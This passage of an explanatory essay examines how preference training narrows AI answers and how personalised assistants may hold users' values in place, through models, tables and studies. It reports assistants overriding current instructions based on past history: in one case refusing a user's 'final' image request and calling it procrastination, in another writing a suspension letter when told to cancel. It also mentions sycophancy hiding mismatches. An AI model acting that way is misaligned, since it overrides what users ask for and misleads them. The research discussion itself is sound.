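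If raters prefer the more familiar of two equally correct answers, they aren't necessarily biased, because familiar phrasing may be easier to read, which is a good reason to prefer it. The preference becomes a problem if it leads raters to choose a common opinion over an equally well-supported but less common one simply because they have seen it more often.

The two explanations are compatible, and a small calculation shows how they work together. Suppose the starting model gives a conventional answer twice as often as an unusual one, and people think the answers are equally good. Suppose also that familiarity adds half the logarithm of an answer's starting probability to its score. About 59% of picks will then go to the conventional answer. The trained model gives it this often:

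| | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters have no typicality bias | 67% | 67% |
| Raters have a typicality bias | 74% | 98% |

Without the bias, training preserves the 2:1 ratio at any value of β. With the bias and a strong penalty, the conventional answer gains only seven points. With the bias and a weak penalty, the unusual answer almost disappears. Because raters and the objective each increase the other's effect, there may be no single way to divide the narrowing between them.

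*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a remedy that leaves training unchanged. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the user might ask for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, and a program then draws one joke using those probabilities. But the probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as just asking for many answers, or worse. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% without probabilities and 87.2% with them. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

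These prompts resemble the one Zhang and colleagues used to create diverse candidates. Results from all of them suggest that a trained model can still produce many of the alternatives it rarely offers by default. That is encouraging for users who know to ask for these alternatives, but it doesn't show which stage of training made them rare. Some of the narrowing may happen before anyone compares two answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that training on example answers can leave a model too narrow or too varied, depending on the model and the examples.

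Developers can also act between rating and training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that keeps good but rare answers when selecting the training data. This could offset a preference for typical text, provided whoever decides which rare answers are good doesn't share that preference.

### An experiment that would divide the blame

Zhang and colleagues' experiment is a good template because it changed the candidates and held the prompts and labelling method fixed. Researchers could extend it to the other stages, starting from one model and one set of prompts, with the same people supplying the picks. Four repairs would be under test:

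- asking for diverse candidates together instead of sampling them independently;
- estimating how much familiarity sways the raters, using pairs of equally good answers, and subtracting it from the scores;
- fitting a calibrated ensemble instead of one reward function;
- giving entropy its own weight in the objective.

The researchers would train ten models: one with no repairs, four with a single repair each, one with all four repairs, and four with all but one. The last four are needed because the stages interact, so a repair that matters could seem unimportant when tested alone. Suppose 40% of people want a religious reply to the message about loss, and the unrepaired model gives one 1% of the time. Diverse candidates alone might raise this only to 3%, because optimisation still favours the majority. All four repairs together might raise it to 38%, while the other three without diverse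 candidates might raise it only to 9%.

For the ten versions, the researchers would need to collect human picks for only two sets of candidates, because the other repairs reuse the same picks. To measure how much disagreement was left at each stage, they would record how many candidate sets contained both kinds of reply, how raters' picks divided, what split the reward functions implied, and how often the trained model gave each reply. People who didn't know which version had produced an answer would classify it by the view it expressed, so that a new metaphor wouldn't count as a new value. The target would come from a separate sample of the population.

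The prompts should include questions of fact, such as the one about boiling kidney beans, to test whether a remedy restores the raters' mistakes along with their disagreements. It has done so if religious and secular replies match people's wishes but the model also gives dangerous cooking advice more often.

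## Whether personalised assistants would hold their users' values in place

Fitting a separate reward function to each person avoids averaging different people together. But each function describes what that person chose in the past, and an assistant that acts on it every day could make it harder for them to change. An assistant with a memory keeps learning, unlike the system in Carroll and colleagues' account of reward lock-in, so its effect depends partly on how fast it learns.

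Nadia, a hypothetical consultant, puts work first when she starts using an assistant. Over the next few years her parents become frail, and she slowly comes to care more about being near them. Her assistant has learned from hundreds of messages in which she accepted every project. When a new client writes, the assistant drafts a warm acceptance and suggests hiring a carer for the weekend. Nadia could rewrite the draft, but it is good and sounds like her.

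Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, built a mathematical model of what could happen if everybody had such an assistant.

### An estimate that trails its user

The model describes each user with three quantities:

- V is what the user values now.
- M is the assistant's estimate of V.
- E is the set of values that would serve the user best in current conditions.

In Nadia's case, a single scale could run from caring only about work to caring only about family. The simulations use 60 such scales and 1,000 users.

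At each step, the assistant moves its estimate part of the way towards the user's current values:

change in M = λ(V − M)

Here λ is the assistant's learning rate. With λ = 0.1, the estimate closes a tenth of the gap per step. The user's values move too:

change in V = w(E − V) + α(M − V)

The first term is learning from experience, at rate w, as when Nadia spends a weekend with her parents and finds that she doesn't miss work. The second is the assistant's pull, where α measures how strongly the user is drawn back towards the assistant's estimate, although Tomašev and colleagues call it "alignment strength". Their simulations add random exploration and the influence of friends.

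Suppose conditions change in one direction at a constant speed v. Eventually V and M move at that speed as well, with the user behind the conditions and the assistant behind the user. The estimate can move at speed v only if it is v/λ behind the user. The assistant then pulls the user back by αv/λ per step, so learning has to supply v + αv/λ. Since learning supplies w times the user's lag,

lag = (v + αv/λ) / w = [(α + λ) / (λw)] · v

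The table uses the model's default values of w = 0.05 and v = 0.002. The last column applies the same equations to a single sudden change in conditions, ignoring the influence of friends.

| Pull (α) | Learning rate (λ) | Lag | Steps behind | Steps to make up half of a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 20 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 40 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 120 | 80 |
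| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 40 | 27 |

Nadia would be 20 steps behind even without an assistant, because people take time to adjust. The assistant multiplies this lag by 1 + α/λ. A strong pull therefore adds little to the lag if the assistant updates its estimate quickly, as the last row shows.

In the model, the user loses about 1% of the best achievable utility with a lag of 0.08 and about 11% with a lag of 0.24. A step has no set length in the model, so 120 steps are four months if a step is a day and more than two years if it is a week.

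The formula also assumes that conditions keep changing in the same direction. In the simulations, the gradual change goes in a random direction at each step, so much of it cancels out. That change alone would typically cause a lag of about 0.006 without the assistant's pull and 0.015 at α = 0.5. The pull matters most for persistent trends, such as parents growing older.

### Sudden changes and the trust trap

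Tomašev and colleagues also simulated a sudden, extreme change in conditions and followed the population for another 120 steps. People with a weak pull (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, while those with a strong pull (α = 0.5) were still far behind at the end. The equations for a single user imply that people with the weak pull would have closed about 94% of the gap by then, and those with the strong pull about 63%.

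The paper describes the second group as trapped, which is too strong for the basic model. Its appendix proves that the effects of any single shock fade whenever the parameters are all positive. The equations describe a delay, though a long enough delay could outlast the period in which changing would have helped.

Users in the model use an assistant more the better it matches their current values, and they do not check whether those values still suit their circumstances. The probability of use is exp(−γ(V − M)²), where V − M is the gap between user and assistant and γ is 5 by default. Under steady change, this gap is v/λ, or 0.02 at the default settings, regardless of the strength of the pull. Use therefore stays at 99.8% whether users' values are 0.04 or 0.24 behind their circumstances.

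Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*. After the extreme shock, use would fall to about 70% with the weak pull but only to about 94% with the strong pull. People under the strong pull would hardly have changed, so they would see little wrong with an assistant that hasn't changed either. A sycophantic assistant makes the trap worse by hiding any remaining mismatch.

The paper explains the trap as a feedback loop in which trust leads to more use, and more use leads to more influence. The equations leave out the second step, because the pull α is constant and so acts just as strongly on someone who has almost stopped using the assistant. Tomašev and colleagues give a more general version, in which the pull depends on use and on how easily the person is influenced, but they don't simulate it. In that version, a user who noticed small mismatches and left would escape the pull.

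### When institutions follow their members

Nadia's employer might offer leave for carers once enough of its staff want it. If assistants slow the staff's change of heart, the policy comes later too. To represent this, Tomašev and colleagues let conditions respond to the population's average values at a rate κ. The speed of social change is then

v / [1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)]

where v is now the speed at which outside forces alone would move conditions. With κ = 0.05 and the defaults for the rest, society changes at a half of that speed without the assistants' pull, a third at α = 0.1 and a seventh at α = 0.5. The paper calls this "double stagnation".

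This slowdown would be hard to notice. At α = 0.5, people would be about 0.034 behind their institutions, less than the 0.04 in the basic model with no pull. A survey comparing people's values with the rules they live under would show a close match, because both would have slowed down.

In this model, if everybody faces the same conditions, the average user's lag is the same however strongly people influence one another, because their friends are on average just as far behind.

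But societies can change even when individuals don't. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people's core values depend on the conditions of their early lives, and that a society's values shift as new generations replace older ones. A young adult's new assistant would have no long-established habits to preserve. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers only changes within one generation, because its simulated population never ages.

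### An assumed pull

Tomašev and colleagues chose to include a pull towards the assistant's estimate in the equation for V, and they chose its size. In the persuasion experiments they cite, people moved towards a position the experimenters had chosen, rather than back towards their own earlier views.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) made a closer measurement in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas and to fill in a standard questionnaire about their values. Some discussed a dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed to help them think without recommending anything. The others read a fixed text of considerations that the same models had generated. Afterwards, those who had talked to a model put more weight on personal goals, relative to duties and concern for others, by 0.31 to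 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale. By the next task, which everyone did without AI help, the difference had almost disappeared.

So an ordinary conversation can shift the values people apply to a decision, even when the AI system isn't arguing for anything. But the shift in the study was in one common direction, whereas in the model each person would be pulled towards their own past. The shift also faded within one task. If repeated daily, such shifts might add up or keep fading, and the study wasn't designed to test which.

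There is better evidence that assistants act on outdated estimates. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, collected public reports of assistants using a person's history against their current request. In one report, a user asked for a last image, and the assistant refused, listing the day's earlier "final" attempts and calling the request procrastination. Yang then ran an experiment with 360 people, keeping the past conversation and current instruction the same for everyone. When the assistant wrote a letter suspending an arrangement instead of cancelling it as instructed, 75% of participants sent the letter. Eleven of the senders said they still wanted to cancel.

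This resembles Nadia's draft to her client, in that the user accepts finished work that follows an earlier version of her wishes. When the assistant openly resisted, fewer people completed the task, but the letters they sent followed the instruction. The experiment therefore supports the part of the model in which an assistant acts on M after the user's wishes have changed. It provides little evidence about α, because sending the wrong letter once doesn't show that anyone's values have changed.

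### Who decides which values fit

Tomašev and colleagues prove that under steady change, a stronger pull always lowers the user's utility, so the best pull is as close to zero as possible. This result is weaker evidence against personalisation than it sounds, because the assistant in the model gives the user almost no benefit. It acts on an estimate that is further behind than the user's own values, so under steady change Nadia would do better by handling everything herself. A real assistant might save her ten hours a week, which she could spend with her parents.

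The assistant might also help Nadia learn. If talking through her situation doubled w from 0.05 to 0.1, her lag at α = 0.1 would fall from 0.08 to 0.04, the same as with no assistant. But the assistant could equally hinder her learning by filtering what she finds out about the world. In an extension of the model that includes this filtering, her lag would rise from 0.08 to 0.18 if half of what she learned came through the assistant's old picture of her.

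The model's account of good values is harder to accept. It treats E as the point people's values should reach and scores people by their distance from it. For Nadia, this means her circumstances determine the correct amount to care about her parents. But two people in her position could reasonably make different choices, and the one who kept working wouldn't necessarily be failing to adapt.

Conditions can also change for the worse. If a government starts punishing its critics, the values that serve a citizen best, by the model's measure, become those of someone who keeps quiet. An assistant that held her to her earlier belief in free speech would lower her score, though she might be grateful that it did. Tomašev and colleagues accept that the model cannot distinguish adaptive from harmful change, and that an attachment to earlier preferences may sometimes protect people.

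The remedy that Tomašev and colleagues propose has the same difficulty. The assistant would weaken its pull whenever its user was far from E and restore it once she had caught up. In their simulation, this frees a user whom a constant pull of 0.8 would have held back. The assistant must raise its learning rate at the same time, or its estimate of her values will lag and pull her back when the pull returns. Both adjustments depend on the distance between V and E, which an assistant could calculate only if it knew which values its user ought to have. It would then face the same problem as the designer who must choose which of Alice's selves to serve. Tomašev and colleagues say that a real system would need substitute signals for this distance.

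Raising λ permanently is a simpler remedy because the assistant needs to know only what the user values now. The drawback is that its estimate becomes noisier. In the model, the assistant observes V exactly, but a real assistant sees choices, some of which are impulses or mistakes. At λ = 0.1, the estimate smooths out random errors about as well as an average of 19 observations. At λ = 0.5, it does only as well as an average of three, so if Nadia had one bad week, her assistant might conclude that she hated her job. The assistant could avoid some of these errors by asking her. After she has rewritten two acceptances as refusals, it would learn more from one question about whether she wants fewer clients than from another month of drafts.

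### Whether assistants would make people alike

A personal assistant that holds each user to their past values should preserve the differences between users. But Tomašev and colleagues warn of "normative mode collapse", in which groups living in different conditions converge on one set of values that suits none of them.

In the main theorem on this question, the convergence comes from social influence, not from the assistants. The theorem assumes that conditions stay fixed, so each assistant's estimate M eventually catches up with its user's values V, and the pull α(M − V) becomes zero. People's values then depend only on learning from their own conditions and on the influence of other people. Suppose the best values are +1 for one group and −1 for the other, and that social influence has the same weight as learning, 0.05. The groups then settle at about +0.33 and −0.33, whatever the value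 of α.

In an appendix, the paper describes a different way that AI systems produce uniformity. Developers write principles for their models, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. If every assistant's estimate is partly drawn towards one such set of values, C, it never fully matches its user's values, so the assistant's pull on the user never disappears. Suppose the draw towards C and the assistant's learning rate are both 0.1, C is neutral between the groups, and the groups have no contact. The groups still settle at +0.5 and −0.5 if α = 0.1, and at about +0.17 and −0.17 if α = 0.5.

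In the model, assistants that train on one another's output would also grow alike, even if their users never met. These are stronger reasons to worry about uniformity than personalisation is. Zhang and colleagues found that 21 language models all leaned towards the same values, which makes a common pull plausible, whether it comes from written principles or from the training data.

A pull towards a common point should move people more the further away they start, reducing the differences between them. Rahman and colleagues found a common shift but no detectable convergence. But with only about 50 people in each of their four groups, they could easily have missed a 10% reduction in the spread.

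### Opinions that come back as evidence

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes another way AI systems could stop a society changing its mind. It uses "lock-in" to mean one set of beliefs becoming dominant while the alternatives fade. In the paper's model, a group of people and one shared AI system try to estimate a quantity, such as how much sleep an adult needs. Each person gathers some of their own evidence. The AI system learns from everybody's opinions and reports a combined view, which people treat as independent advice.

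But the advice isn't independent. Someone who believes that six hours is enough passes this on to the AI system, hears it reflected in the answer, and becomes more confident. The AI system then learns from that confidence, so the same evidence counts again. Let N be the number of participants including the AI system, τ₁ the weight that it gives to each person's view and τ₂ the weight that each person gives to its view. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's view as much as one's own. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group settles on a false answer if

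(N − 1) · τ₁ · τ₂ > 1

and otherwise reaches the truth. The left-hand side is how much a piece of evidence grows on each trip from the people to the AI system and back. With 100 people and both weights at 0.11, it is 1.21, and after 20 trips the earliest evidence counts about 45 times over. New evidence arrives too slowly to compete, so the errors in the first few observations become permanent.

By this formula, personal assistants would be safer than a shared one. Lock-in among 100 people requires the product of the two weights to exceed only 0.01, but for one person with one assistant it has to exceed 1. Qiu and colleagues point out that lock-in is still possible with personal assistants, since personalisation can turn one large echo chamber into many small ones. A personal assistant is designed to accept what its user says, so the first weight may be high. Lock-in would then require the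 user to trust the assistant about as much as their own judgment.

The model concerns beliefs that can be true or false. Nadia's question about work and family has no correct answer that more evidence would reveal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. It does apply to beliefs that support her values, such as her belief about how much help her parents need.

Qiu and colleagues tested the idea in ordinary language with simulations of 100 agents, all played by GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents held opinions on questions from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", played by the same model, that had learned its views from them. On all four questions, opinions clustered near one extreme by the end. However, the set-up makes agreement likely, because the agents had instructions to trust the authority and received no new evidence about the question.

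Qiu and colleagues took their real-world data from WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, picked out those related to morality, politics or religion, and measured their variety. If the feedback loop exists, variety should fall over time, and fall faster after each switch to a model trained on newer data.

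The first prediction had mixed results. Variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. The second prediction did better, since the trend on the main measure turned downwards at all three switches that could be studied. A further analysis followed individual heavy users, to check that the change didn't come from a different mix of people. All six measures of variety pointed downwards, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure, with 181 users, was not.

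Something else may have changed on the same dates, and Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The measure also depends on what people mention to a chatbot, which is a poor guide to their values. A man who stops asking a chatbot about religion may have found a priest to talk to, and people who use a new model mainly for coding will mention fewer moral ideas even if their values haven't changed. WildChat users weren't talking to assistants that had learned about them over years, so we can't tell from these data whether such an assistant would keep Nadia's values in place.

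### Measuring the pull

Researchers could measure λ without involving any users by adapting the method in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023). In that study, automated accounts first watched the same sequence of videos so that YouTube's recommender had the same viewing history for each. One experiment estimated the recommender's "forgetting time".

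To test an assistant, researchers could send it the same work-first messages from two accounts for a year, then switch one account to family-first messages. A third account would send family-first messages throughout. The researchers would count the conversations until the assistant treated the switched account like the third one. If 35% of the initial difference in treatment between those two accounts remained after ten conversations, λ would be about 0.1 per conversation, since 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35.

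Estimating α requires real people whose values are changing. If somebody's values are stable, the assistant's estimate matches them and the model predicts no pull. New parents, recent retirees and people who have just moved country would be good candidates. Researchers would randomly give half of them an assistant whose memory stops before the change, and the other half one that knows only their recent conversations. The assistants would be equally capable, so any difference in how the two groups' values moved would come from the age of the estimate. A third group without an assistant would show how fast people adjust by themselves, which would give w. Researchers should ask about values on days when people haven't recently used the assistant, because the effect Rahman and colleagues found faded quickly.

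Suppose new parents rated the importance of work at 9 out of 10 before the birth and rate it at 6 when the study begins. A month later, those whose assistant still uses the 9 rate it at 6.3, while those whose assistant has the up-to-date rating still rate it at 6. The old estimate moved people 0.3 points across a 3-point gap, so α is about 0.1 per month, or 0.005 per conversation at 20 conversations a month. If the assistant normally learned at λ = 0.1 per conversation, this pull would lengthen its users' lag by only 5%, but at λ = 0.005 it would double the lag.
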